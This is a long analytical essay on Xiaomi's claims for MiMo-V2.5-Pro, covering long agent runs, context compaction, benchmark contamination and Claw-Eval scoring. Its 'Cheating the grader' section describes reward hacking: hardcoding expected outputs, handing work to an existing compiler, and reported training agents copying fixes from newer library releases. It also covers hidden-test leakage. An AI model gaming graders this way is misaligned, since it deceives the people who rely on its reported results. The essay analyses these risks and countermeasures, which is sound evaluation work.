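This is probably the most charitable reading of the claim about the compiler. Whether the claim is also impressive depends on which tests the model had been using. If it worked with practice tests, and Xiaomi ran the hidden ones only on the finished compiler and on saved copies, a perfect score at the first submission would be impressive. If the model had been seeing hidden test results all along, it already knew it would pass, and the first submission was a formality.

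Zhang may also have meant that the model succeeded the first time Xiaomi gave it the task. That would be the most informative meaning, since Xiaomi hasn't reported the number of attempts anywhere else, but Zhang's wording would be an odd way to say it.

None of these readings explains how the editor could have passed all tests, since Xiaomi's other accounts don't mention any tests for it. The model may have written some itself, or Xiaomi may have had a checklist that it never published. Zhang may also have extended the compiler's result to the editor because he was describing both projects in one sentence.

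## How can a model keep working for hours without losing the thread?

Over several hundred tool calls, small mistakes can pile up until one spoils the result, and the record of the work can grow until the model can no longer use it well. These problems are rare in a job of five calls.

### Errors over hundreds of steps

Suppose each step of a run has a 99.9% chance of containing no fatal error, independent of the other steps. The chance of getting through all 672 steps of the compiler run is then 0.999^672, or about 51%. For the video editor's 1,868 steps, it is about 15%. At 99% per step, a 672-step run would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

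The compiler run was less improbable than this reckoning suggests, because most programming errors ruin the result only if the model never finds and repairs them. The first version of the compiler failed 96 tests, and the model went on to fix every one of those failures.

Suppose the model makes a serious error in 1% of its steps but later repairs 90% of them. Then only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and the chance of success over 672 steps is back to 51%. If the model repairs 99% of its errors, the chance is 94%.

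| Share of errors repaired (1% of steps contain one) | Success over 672 steps | Success over 1,868 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 51% | 15% |
| 99% | 94% | 83% |

Raising the share of errors the model fixes from 90% to 99% reduces the number left unfixed as much as making a tenth as many errors in the first place. Repairs add little time. With errors in about 1% of steps, a 672-step run has about seven errors, and if each takes ten steps to fix, the run grows by about 70 steps.

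Real errors aren't independent. If the model chooses a bad way to store arrays, every later step that involves arrays may go wrong, and the repair takes more work the longer the model waits. The model also needs some way to notice the error. Xiaomi writes that agents often lack outside signals that would correct them during long jobs. When the model built the compiler, the tests provided that signal.

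### A record that outgrows the window

If each tool call and its result add 1,500 tokens to the record, 672 calls produce about a million tokens, which fills MiMo-V2.5-Pro's context window. The editor's 1,868 calls would produce 2.8 million. The 1,500 figure is an assumption, but the editor's record would fit in one window only if the average were below about 535 tokens, which is perhaps fifty lines of code.

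Much of this text soon becomes useless. In *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that when one model worked on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, tool results made up 56% of the tokens in its record and tool calls another 28%. In a coding job these are mostly file contents, test reports and code the model has written, and the next edit can make any of them out of date.

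A model's performance starts to decline well before its context window is full, which researchers call *context rot*. Xiaomi found that models follow instructions less reliably as the input grows, because tool output dilutes the few sentences that describe the task. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a model that can solve a problem from a clean start often fails when its input includes its own earlier flawed reasoning.

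### A longer window

The simplest remedy is a longer context window, but this takes a lot of memory and computation. A language model uses earlier tokens to generate each new one, through a process called *attention*. To avoid reprocessing the whole text each time, the machine stores some numbers for each earlier token in each layer of the model. This store, called the *KV cache*, can become enormous for a long text.

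MiMo-V2.5-Pro saves most of this space by restricting 60 of its 70 layers to the last 128 tokens, while the other ten use the whole text. Xiaomi says this makes the cache nearly seven times smaller. Based on the dimensions in the model card, a million tokens should require about 26 billion stored numbers, compared with 179 billion if all 70 layers used the whole text.

A model that can process a million tokens may still use them poorly. Xiaomi tested this with GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI. The prompt contains a long list of arrows between nodes, whose names are meaningless strings of digits and letters. The model must either find all the nodes exactly a given number of steps from a starting node (a *breadth-first search*) or list a node's parents, which are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. If the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D, the only node two steps from A is D, and the parents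 of D are B and C. This is trivial with four arrows, but much harder when the list fills a million tokens and the relevant arrows could be anywhere in it.

| Model and prompt length | Breadth-first search | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 512,000 tokens | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, one million tokens | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro, one million tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In its written account, Xiaomi gives no score for the older model, MiMo-V2-Pro, at 512,000 tokens, but says that its performance falls rapidly past 128,000. The newer model is clearly much better, but both of its scores fall by about a third when the prompt doubles from 512,000 tokens to a million. The search is probably harder because each step depends on the one before, so missing an arrow early leads to more wrong answers later.

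A job that fills the context window would therefore have the model working at its weakest near the end, when there is the most finished work to damage. But the danger is probably smaller in programming than GraphWalks results suggest, because a coding agent that has lost track of a function can reopen the file, while a model doing GraphWalks has to find everything in the prompt.

### Summaries, notes and tests

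The usual alternative is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces old material with something shorter. In a compiler project, it might replace 200,000 tokens of edits and error messages with a page listing the finished parts, the remaining failures and the next task. The model then continues from that page.

The page can omit something important. Li and colleagues describe a web-search task in which the model had to establish four facts before it could name a mushroom. A harness that compacted the context at fixed intervals erased the four facts after the model had verified them, and the model guessed the wrong mushroom. Without any compaction, the model used up its budget and gave no answer.

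One remedy is to let the model choose when to compact its context, with a short set of rules: compact after finishing a subtask, but not in the middle of a line of reasoning. On the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, this improved the scores of three models by 5 to 9 percentage points over no compaction. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, one of the three, gained 5.3 points. The rules mattered a great deal, because when models had only the compaction tool, some used it at bad moments and others never used it.

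Errors also build up when an agent summarises repeatedly, because each new summary includes a summary of the previous one. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by not summarising. Their program deletes long tool results, shortens tool calls to the tool's name and main arguments, and keeps the most recent exchanges intact. At the next compaction, it discards the entire previous shortened block. The agent can still recover an old file by reopening it from disk.

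This fairly crude method works surprisingly well. With the model Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate was 61.4% when the program compacted at 16,000 tokens, compared with 59.2% for the full record and 55.5% for ordinary summaries at 16,000. The lead over the full record is within the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that the model lost nothing by working with a very small window. At 8,000 tokens, however, the success rate fell to 50%.

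An agent can also keep notes in a file. For the compiler, a useful note might read: "Arrays are stored row by row. Don't reuse register t0 across function calls, because that broke level 8." The file survives compaction, and the agent can reread it later. Notes are particularly good for recording the reasons for decisions, which are hard to work out from finished code.

Tests let the model check what works without relying on its memory. After a compaction, it may not know whether its compiler still handles nested loops, but it can find out by running the tests in one call. The results describe the current code, while an earlier note may be out of date. A test report would have revealed the damage from turn 512 even if the model had lost the earlier record. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts tests among the things an agent can create, run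 and keep as a record of its progress.

Tests only cover what their author thought of, so they can't replace notes. Xiaomi's April announcement doesn't mention tests for the video editor. If the model had none while working, it must have relied much more on its notes and context window.

### MiMo Code

Xiaomi built several of these remedies into its own harness, MiMo Code, which it released on 11 June 2026. MiMo Code probably doesn't explain the April results. The regulator run used Claude Code, and although Xiaomi doesn't name the harness for the other two runs, MiMo Code probably didn't exist yet. Leiphone's *Mimo Code 爆火* (2026), a Chinese news article that examines the source code, repeats Xiaomi's account that five people built the harness in 14 days.

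The harness saves the state of the work when the record reaches about 20%, 45% and 70% of its allotted length. A second agent writes these checkpoints while the main agent keeps working. Each checkpoint has 11 fields, including the current aim, the next action, the errors so far and how the agent fixed them. When the window is nearly full, the harness opens a new one and adds up to about 65,000 tokens from the checkpoint, other notes and the user's recent messages. It keeps the full history on disk in case the agent needs a detail missing from the notes.

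Note-taking starts when the window is only a fifth full because, according to Xiaomi, a model summarises badly when its input is very long. If it waited until the window was nearly full, the model would have to write the most important summary when it was least able to do it well. The early checkpoints also take little compute because, according to Leiphone, the second agent inherits the main agent's KV cache and doesn't have to process the whole conversation again.

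Xiaomi advertises this as "infinite context", but Leiphone points out that the model still has the same finite window and that the compression still loses information. A job can continue through any number of windows, but the model relies on notes for most of it.

MiMo Code also addresses a simpler failure, where an agent sees how much progress it has made and stops too early. The user can write a condition such as "all tests pass", and whenever the agent tries to stop, a separate model call checks the record to see whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent gets an explanation of what is missing and continues. Xiaomi says the check errs more often by keeping a finished job going than by letting an unfinished one stop.

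Xiaomi's *MiMo Code Released and Open-Sourced* compares the company's harness, MiMo Code, with Claude Code, using the same MiMo model in both. The Indian Express' *Xiaomi’s latest AI coding tool claims to outperform Claude Code* identifies the model as MiMo-V2.5-Pro. MiMo Code scored 62% to Claude Code's 57% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, and 73% to 68% on Terminal-Bench 2. Gaining five points without changing the model is useful, but most of these tasks are much shorter than the April runs.

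In the other test, Xiaomi had 576 developers give the same task to both harnesses, again with the same model, and choose the better result without knowing which harness had produced it. This produced 1,213 comparisons with a clear winner. The two harnesses were about equal on jobs of up to 200 steps, but MiMo Code won more than 65% of the time on longer ones.

This is what you'd expect if its memory system helps, because the system has little to do in a short job. But Xiaomi doesn't report how many of the comparisons were long, or which harness's step count it used when the two differed. In some of the long jobs, the developer also kept giving instructions, so the 65% doesn't measure unattended work.

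### "Harness awareness"

In its April announcement, Xiaomi credited the model itself with some of this skill. It said the model showed "harness awareness" throughout the three runs, meaning that the model made full use of the tools around it, managed its own memory and influenced what went into its context.

This could mean reading 40 relevant lines of a file instead of all 2,000, or having a test script print only the failures. These habits would help a great deal over hundreds of calls, but Xiaomi's evidence for them is one sentence, with no measurement, comparison with another model or example from the logs. A simple test would give two models the same harness and task and count the irrelevant tokens each brings into its context.

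Xiaomi's later statements also weaken the claim. When it released MiMo Code, it said that models don't take notes unprompted and advised developers not to "rely solely on the model's self-awareness". It also found that when a model has to keep a log during a difficult repair, it often does both jobs worse, so MiMo Code has a second agent keep the log. MiMo-V2.5-Pro may well be better than other models at managing its context, but two months after praising this ability, Xiaomi designed a harness that depends on it as little as possible.

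### Training for long jobs

Xiaomi has published little about how it trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but says it used the three stages it developed for MiMo-V2-Flash. The model first learns from examples of good answers. Xiaomi then trains several specialist models, called teachers, in areas such as mathematics, safety and tool use. Finally, it trains a single student model to combine their skills.

The teachers for coding learn through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic test scores the result, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes about 120,000 coding tasks for this training, many of them from real bug reports. The model had only three tools, for running commands, editing text and finishing, and Xiaomi didn't prescribe a procedure. The model can still learn to check its code after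 each edit if that leads to more passed tests.

A single pass or fail gives little feedback on a long attempt, because it doesn't show which of several hundred steps went wrong. The last stage, *distillation*, gives feedback on every token. The student attempts the task, and training compares the probability it gave each token it wrote with the probability the relevant teacher would have given, then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it also gets feedback on what to do after it makes a mistake. A model that only copied flawless examples would get little practice at recovering from errors.

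Distillation worked better for MiMo-V2-Flash on short repairs than on long searches. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, the student scored 67.8% before distillation and 73.4% after it, close to the best teacher's 74.2%. On BrowseComp, where an agent may need hundreds of tool calls to answer one question, the student's score rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%, while the teacher scored 51.7%. Xiaomi's announcement and model card give no such figures for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so it isn't clear whether the larger model had the same difficulty.

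*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report, provides better evidence about the successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, from 58.4% to 72.6%. On some of the training tasks, Xiaomi also trained the model directly to find errors by rewarding good working habits, such as checking the effects of a change, provided that the final code passed its tests.

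The training attempts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. If the compiler run produced about a million tokens, even the successor was trained mostly on much shorter tasks.

### Does stability depend on the architecture?

In his July talk, Zhang said that "Long-horizon stability requires architectural guarantees", citing the mixture of short-range and full attention as the example. Xiaomi has some evidence that the details of this design matter. In experiments with a smaller model, limiting the short-range layers to 128 tokens produced a score of 34.4 on one long-text test, slightly above the 32.5 for a model with full attention in every layer. With a limit of 512 tokens, the score fell to 19.6. However, those experiments extended the model's context window only to about 32,000 tokens.

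But the design doesn't guarantee much by itself. MiMo-V2-Pro already had the same kind of mixed attention and a million-token window, and it scored zero on GraphWalks at a million tokens. Its proportion of short-range layers was slightly different (seven to one, compared with six to one in MiMo-V2.5-Pro), but this seems unlikely to account for the whole improvement. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has the same arrangement of layers as MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and it gained 14 points on DeepSWE from reinforcement learning without any change to its architecture.

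The word "requires" is doubtful too, because changes outside the model can make long runs more stable. MiMo Code's advantage past 200 steps is one example. By January 2026, Xiaomi had also found that accuracy on research tasks improved by 5–10% when MiMo-V2-Flash summarised its work and started afresh after using as little as 30% of its context window. Xiaomi concludes in its technical report that less context, managed well, gives better results.

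A weaker version of Zhang's claim is easier to defend. Attention that takes less compute makes a long window practical, both when the model is working and when Xiaomi is training it on long attempts. With a longer window, the model compacts its context less often and so has fewer chances to lose something important.

The research on compaction also doesn't prove that a good harness could replace a long window in a job like the video editor. In perhaps the closest test, Nguyen and colleagues had an agent with a window of 128,000 tokens repeatedly improve programs for graphics processors, in sessions of more than a million tokens. The programs ran 2.23 times as fast as the originals after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400, so the agent was still making progress after several compactions. But 400 steps is only about a fifth of the editor run, and the agent could measure the speed of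 its programs as it went.

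## How much does a perfect test score prove?

The compiler's score of 233 out of 233 is the most precise result in Xiaomi's announcement, but it could mislead in four ways. The model may have remembered a published solution, or it may have seen the "hidden" tests while it worked. The tests may miss serious bugs, and Xiaomi may have made many attempts and reported the best one.

### Published solutions

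Anyone can download a finished solution to the Peking University project. Kira, MaxXing's example compiler for the course, is written in Rust, as Xiaomi's had to be, and Docs.rs' *Koopa*, the documentation for the Koopa library, links to it. Many students have also put their compilers online, as have teams from the Chinese compiler contest that uses SysY. One team's slides, *A Brief Analysis of Software Analysis Implementation in Compiler Optimizations*, describe a compiler of about 15,000 lines of Rust that produces RISC-V code.

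Language models learn from large amounts of public code, so MiMo-V2.5-Pro very probably saw some of these compilers in training. Researchers call it *contamination* when a model's training data includes a test's answers or close variants of them. "From scratch" can then mean only that the model started without a half-finished compiler, whereas a student who starts that way usually hasn't read a dozen finished ones.

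Contamination comes in degrees. The model might have reproduced Kira from memory. It might have remembered Kira's design, such as how it represents arrays, and written its own code around that. Or it might have known only what any experienced compiler writer knows. That would be fair, since an engineer who had already written three compilers would also finish this one faster than a student.

The 59% score at the first compile doesn't distinguish well between a half-remembered Kira and a sound original design that still needed debugging, because either would be a complete compiler with mistakes in it. The later repairs also fit both, since a misremembered line takes much the same work to fix as an original mistake.

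They do count against the first possibility, though. Kira presumably passes the course's correctness tests, so a faithful copy should have passed about 213 tests at the first compile, not 137. A model that was copying also wouldn't need 672 tool calls. Whatever MiMo-V2.5-Pro remembered, it still had to debug the compiler for hours, and it succeeded.

### How much contamination inflates scores

The most relevant measurement comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested MiMo-V2.5-Base, a smaller model in the same series without post-training. Each model received a few solved problems from a benchmark and one new problem, and could keep writing after its answer. A model that then wrote out other problems from the same benchmark word for word, with the official solutions, must have seen them in training, because they weren't in the input.

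MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It normally scores 98.78%, but only 25.76% if every problem it reproduced counts as wrong. The lower figure understates the model's skill, since a model can often solve an easy exercise it has memorised without relying on memory. But nobody can tell from the normal score how much of it is skill. Comparable models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced less than 10% of the same exercises, so this much leakage is avoidable.

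A whole compiler is much harder to memorise than a ten-line function, and HumanEval is far more famous than Kira. Across all 20 benchmarks in the study, the same adjustment lowered MiMo-V2.5-Base's average only from 80.0 to 75.0.

Slightly changing familiar tasks gives a better idea of how contamination affects longer jobs. The MaxxBench benchmark alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models kept about four-fifths of their scores. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, which would explain some of the drop.

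OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also contained leaked solutions and other hidden information, and models did "substantially worse" when auditors removed them.

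Other researchers have found less evidence of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions with the official ones on a newer benchmark and found them too different to have been memorised word for word. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the largest models tended to show the least contamination, perhaps because they rely more on general knowledge. This is mildly reassuring, since MiMo-V2.5-Pro is very large.

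For the compiler, the middle possibility seems most likely. The model probably had a good idea of what a finished SysY compiler looks like but still had to write and debug most of the code itself. That is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on a project that nobody has published.

### What "hidden" meant

The course hides these tests from its students, but Xiaomi may not have hidden them from its model. Xiaomi says only that the model "diagnosed the failures" when two tests broke, which doesn't establish whether it could see the tests themselves.

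| What the model had during the run | What the perfect score would show |
|---|---|
| The hidden test programs and their expected results | The model can repair a compiler until a known set of programs works |
| Only a list of which hidden tests passed | The model can track down bugs from very little information, but it still tuned the compiler to these tests |
| The course's public tests, while Xiaomi ran the hidden ones on saved copies | The compiler works on programs that played no part in its development |
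| Only tests that the model wrote, while Xiaomi ran the hidden ones on saved copies | The same, and the model can also work out what needs testing |

If the model could see the test programs when the two array tests broke at turn 512, it could run one, see that it printed 7 instead of 5, and trace the wrong number to its source. If it could see only a list of passes and failures, it would know that two array tests had stopped working after its last change, but to find the cause it would have to compare the old code with the new or write small array programs until one failed. If it could see neither the programs nor the results, it would have to write its own tests to notice that anything had broken.

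Xiaomi's account settles very little of this. The model is unlikely to have written the whole compiler without feedback, because Xiaomi contrasts the first compile with what came after "a single test was run". Xiaomi also says that the model perfected each group of tests before moving to the next, which is easiest to explain if the model was getting results for each group. The account probably means that the model could run the suite, or at least received its results.

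But the model may have been looking at the public tests, since it could have used the course's test scripts just as students do. If the practice tests also follow the levels of the tutorial, a mistake with arrays could have broken tests in both sets. Xiaomi wrote in its beta notice that the model "self-diagnosed" the problem, which also leaves unclear what it was looking at.

Using test results well is a proper part of programming, for a model as for a person. But if the model used the results while writing the compiler, the score is weaker evidence of how the compiler will do on new programs.

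Tests can also leak before a run begins. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that involves harmonising a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a set range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges, correctly. In 9 of 63 tasks that it worked on normally, its output included rules that seemed to come from hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. No one has reported anything like this for the Peking University suite, but keeping the test files out of the model's folder wouldn't rule it out.

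### Programs the tests don't include

Even if Xiaomi kept the tests completely secret, passing all 233 wouldn't prove that the compiler is correct. If the tests were a random sample of programs, a compiler that gets 1% of all programs wrong would still pass all 233 about 10% of the time (0.99^233). If the suite has only about 130 different programs, the figure is 27%. The course's tests aren't a random sample. They were presumably chosen to cover every feature, so they should catch more bugs than a random sample would, but only the kinds of bug that someone thought of.

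To find bugs that a test suite misses, compiler researchers generate programs at random, a method called *fuzzing*. A generator might write a program with five nested loops, three arrays and a condition no person would write. Nobody knows in advance what the program should print, so the researchers compile it with two compilers and compare the outputs, which is called *differential testing*. If a trusted compiler's version prints 1,204 and the new compiler's version prints 1,196, the new compiler is probably wrong. The generator has to avoid programs whose behavior the language doesn't fully define, such as one that reads past the end of an array, because two correct compilers may produce different outputs for them.

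This would be easy for SysY because almost every SysY program is also a C program. Someone could compile the programs with GCC, link in the course's small input and output library, and run them to get the expected outputs.

The best-known test of this kind on an AI-written compiler is by John Regehr, a computer scientist whose group made two widely used generators, Csmith and YARPGen. Regehr (2026) tested a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude. An earlier report on GitHub had found that this compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Such errors, called *miscompilations*, are the worst kind of compiler bug because the compiler gives no warning and the finished program does the wrong thing.

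Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so that it could fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith produced no miscompilations. A modest number of repairs had made the compiler look correct on the part of C that the two generators cover. Regehr had thought it might be too specialised for its original tests to ever handle C in general.

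The bugs suggest that a SysY compiler should do better at the start. Going by Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 involved integers of different sizes or signed versus unsigned numbers. For instance, the compiler assumed that many unsigned 32-bit numbers would also fit in a signed 32-bit integer, so it could divide large ones incorrectly. The course's version of SysY almost certainly has only one kind of integer, so mistakes like these can't occur.

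The 11th bug could occur in SysY. To save time, the compiler merged a comparison with a later jump, without checking whether another instruction might change the register in between. Mistakes like this are easy to make in optimisations, and Regehr writes that most of the bugs that random testing finds in mature compilers are in their optimisers. Only 20 of the 233 tests in Xiaomi's suite are performance tests. If MiMo's compiler has serious bugs, most of them are probably in its optimiser.

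Axon, another compiler written by a coding agent, was even less reliable at first. Its developer had tested it mainly on one small set of benchmarks. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports that most random inputs exposed a problem. Some of these problems made the compiled program slower but not incorrect, because Axon discards any optimisation that it can't prove preserves the program's meaning. As with Claude's compiler, after a small number of automatic repairs, new random inputs exposed no more problems.

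It would be unfair to expect fuzzing to find no bugs in MiMo's compiler. *GapForge* (2026) reports 12 failures in GCC and LLVM, including four miscompilations, found by a new generator within a 24-hour limit. If compilers that experts have worked on for decades still have such bugs, a course project will certainly have some. The perfect score suggests that MiMo's compiler handles the features the course teaches, at least in the combinations the tests cover.

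### Cheating the grader

A compiler can also pass a test without translating the program. Suppose a test program counts the prime numbers below 10,000 and should print 1,229. A compiler could check whether the source code contains the function name `count_primes` and, if it does, produce assembly that prints 1,229 instead of translating the program's loops. If someone then changed the limit to 20,000, the compiled program would still print 1,229, when the correct answer is 2,262.

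This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting the grader without doing the intended task. There are subtler ways to do it. RISC-V tools like those in the course's software image normally include a ready-made C compiler. A few lines of Rust could hand each SysY program to that compiler and return the result. The model could also have downloaded Kira if it had internet access, which Xiaomi neither confirms nor rules out.

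Xiaomi's models have looked up answers during training. The technical report on the successor, *MiMo-V2.6*, says that early experiments revealed a tendency towards reward hacking in MiMo. Its examples come from tasks in which an agent has to repair an old version of a program. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the fix in its source code. Another, asked to repair the plotting library Matplotlib, downloaded the latest version and looked there. In such cases the code passed the tests, but the agent had copied the repair.

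Xiaomi describes several countermeasures:

- It trained the model on examples in which it recognises such a mistake and goes back to working from the task description.
- It removed later versions of each project from the file history, along with logs, caches and compiled files that could reveal the solution, and cut off network access to published fixes.
- It had a special "hack agent" search every task for ways to cheat, closed the gaps, and repeated this until the agent found no more.
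- It continued to inspect attempts during training, and gave no reward for a confirmed hack.

The hack agent kept finding new exploits after each round of cleaning, including many that Xiaomi hadn't seen before. So a developer can't safely assume that a task is clean just because the obvious shortcuts are gone.

In the final training run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both versions of the new model. Even at that low rate, each training step of about 25,000 attempts could have included up to 500 confirmed hacks. The true rate may be higher, because the figure covers only hacks that the grader could confirm. Xiaomi had also carefully cleaned these tasks and restricted network access, and it is unclear whether the compiler task had similar protection.

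MiMo-V2.5-Pro came out between two reports that give different accounts of reward hacking in MiMo models. In January 2026, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* described how another company's model, Qwen3-32B, learned during training to look for the solution in later versions of a project. Xiaomi said it had closed this loophole and had repeatedly confirmed that its own model showed no reward hacking. The later report acknowledges the tendency in MiMo models. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, since they may concern different models and tasks, but neither describes how MiMo-V2.5-Pro behaved.

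There are decent reasons to think the compiler passed the tests legitimately. A program that handed its work to an existing C compiler couldn't have passed the 110 Koopa IR tests, because ordinary C compilers don't produce Koopa IR. To store the answers, the model would need to have seen the expected results, and stored answers wouldn't easily explain why reorganising some code broke exactly two tests. In the two AI-written compilers that researchers have fuzzed, the problems were ordinary bugs. Rinard looked specifically for reward hacking in Axon and in the agent's repairs, and found no evidence of it.

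Ten minutes of reading the source code would probably show whether the compiler used tricks to pass the tests, at least crude ones like `count_primes`. Xiaomi could easily have published the code.

### One success

If Xiaomi gave the model this task exactly once and it succeeded, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 5%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed on a single attempt 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

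More attempts would raise this bound quickly. If all *n* independent attempts succeed, the bound is the rate *p* at which *p*^*n* = 0.05.

| Attempts, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even the 5% holds only if Xiaomi decided to report the result before seeing it. If the company made 20 attempts and would have reported any perfect score, a model with a 5% success rate would have had a 64% chance of producing at least one. Xiaomi may also have tried other projects, or earlier versions of the model, and left out the failures. Since Xiaomi doesn't give the number of attempts, the one success puts no useful lower limit on how often the model succeeds.

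A single success still shows that the model can build such a compiler, which is interesting in itself. A low success rate also matters less when there are good tests. If half of all attempts succeed, a user who runs five at once will get at least one good compiler about 97% of the time, and can use the tests to find it. This doesn't work for something like the video editor, where a person would have to examine every version.

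Xiaomi repeats tests elsewhere, reporting the successor's DeepSWE scores as averages of three runs. Nine more compiler runs would have taken about 39 hours of machine time, or just over four hours if Xiaomi had run them all at once.

### An experiment

An outsider with enough hardware could do most of the necessary work with the downloadable weights. Altering the language would be the most informative change. The altered SysY could do addition before multiplication, so that `2 + 3 * 4` is 20 instead of 14, and the intermediate language could have different instructions from Koopa IR. No published compiler would solve that task. The tests would still be easy to make, because a short program could convert each altered program to ordinary SysY by adding parentheses, then use GCC to get the right answer.

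The experimenter would run the model ten times on the original language and ten times on the altered one, without internet access. At the April pace, the runs would take 86 hours of machine time. The model would get one set of tests to work with, and the experimenter would hold back another set, including thousands of random programs, until the end.

High scores on the altered language would be strong evidence against copying. Low scores would be harder to interpret, because any model trained on C, and many students, would find the new rule awkward, but the kind of failure would help explain them. If the compiler mostly works but keeps giving 14, the model is reverting to the rule it learned from C, as Kimi K3.1 did when it kept applying a remembered test rule after researchers had changed the task to contradict it.

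Repeated runs would help show whether the model had recalled a solution, as well as whether it had been lucky. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) relies on the idea that a memorised solution comes out much the same in every separate session, while solutions that a model works out for itself vary. If ten runs produced compilers with the same unusual structure, there would be reason to suspect memorisation, especially if Kira had that structure too.

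For that comparison, the experimenter would measure how similar each compiler is to Kira and to the students' published solutions, as *SWE Atlas* did with official repairs. Some similarity is unavoidable, since everyone who uses the Koopa library calls the same functions and many follow the same tutorial. The right baseline is the similarity between the compilers of two students who didn't copy from each other.

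The experimenter could also test the model's memory directly. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts describe a task to a model piece by piece, without giving it any of the files, and check whether it mentions details they haven't revealed yet. For the compiler, the experimenter could start with the name of the course and see whether the model produces function names from Kira or programs from the test suite.

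These experiments could show what the model is able to do, but finding out what it had access to in April would require Xiaomi's log. The entries around turn 512 would probably be enough.

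## Does the model use 40–60% fewer tokens?

Xiaomi's token claim comes from Claw-Eval, a benchmark made up largely of office work. In its April announcement, Xiaomi said that MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 64% on the benchmark's Pass^3 measure while using about 70,000 tokens per trajectory. It said this was about 40–60% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used at "comparable capability levels".

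Xiaomi's text doesn't give the three rivals' token counts, but the percentages imply that they used between about 117,000 and 175,000 tokens per trajectory. A count of 70,000 is 40% less than about 117,000 (70,000 / 0.6) and 60% less than 175,000 (70,000 / 0.4).

### What Claw-Eval tests

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks of three kinds. The 161 general tasks range from a simple query in one service to work that involves several, with simulated versions of systems such as email, calendars and customer records. Another 101 tasks involve videos, images and documents, or code that produces something visual, such as a web page. In the remaining 38, the agent advises a simulated client who doesn't volunteer the important facts.

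One of these clients is an impatient psychology professor whose statistics program has produced a puzzling warning. The agent has to ask about the experiment before it can find the cause. A typical general task is sorting emails, which took the agent three turns in the paper's example.

The grader scores each attempt from 0 to 1. It weights task completion at 80% and recovery from tool failures at 20%, then multiplies the result by a safety score, so an agent can't make up for a forbidden action by doing the rest well. An attempt passes at 0.75. The main tests had no deliberate tool failures, so every attempt got full marks for recovery, and a safe attempt could pass by completing about 69% of the task (0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 ≈ 0.75).

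The agent attempts every task three times. *Pass^3* is the share of tasks it passes in all three attempts, while *Pass@3* is the share it passes at least once. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Task | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Counts for Pass@3 | Counts for Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort emails | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Arrange a meeting | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
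| Check an invoice | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | No | No |

The agent scores 67% on Pass@3 but only 33% on Pass^3, which counts a task only if all three attempts pass. A model with the same chance of passing each attempt would need that chance to be about 86% to score 64% on Pass^3.

Ye and colleagues also tested how much a grader misses when it has less evidence. They gave a language model the full transcript of each attempt, including every tool call, but withheld the services' logs and the final state of the files. This grader missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the full grading system found. Human reviewers later agreed with the full system in all 12 cases. The paper calls this grading "trajectory-opaque", which is a little misleading, since the grader could read the entire conversation. It often misapplied a rule to what it read, or excused the agent's behavior.

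The Claw-Eval paper lists only Peking University and the University of Hong Kong as affiliations, although The Decoder described the benchmark as Xiaomi's own. The tasks and the grading code are public, so an outsider could repeat Xiaomi's measurement.

### Were the models comparable?

The paper has results for the three rivals but not for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which came out later. Claw-Eval's public leaderboard lists MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 63.8%, which matches Xiaomi's rounded figure of 64%.

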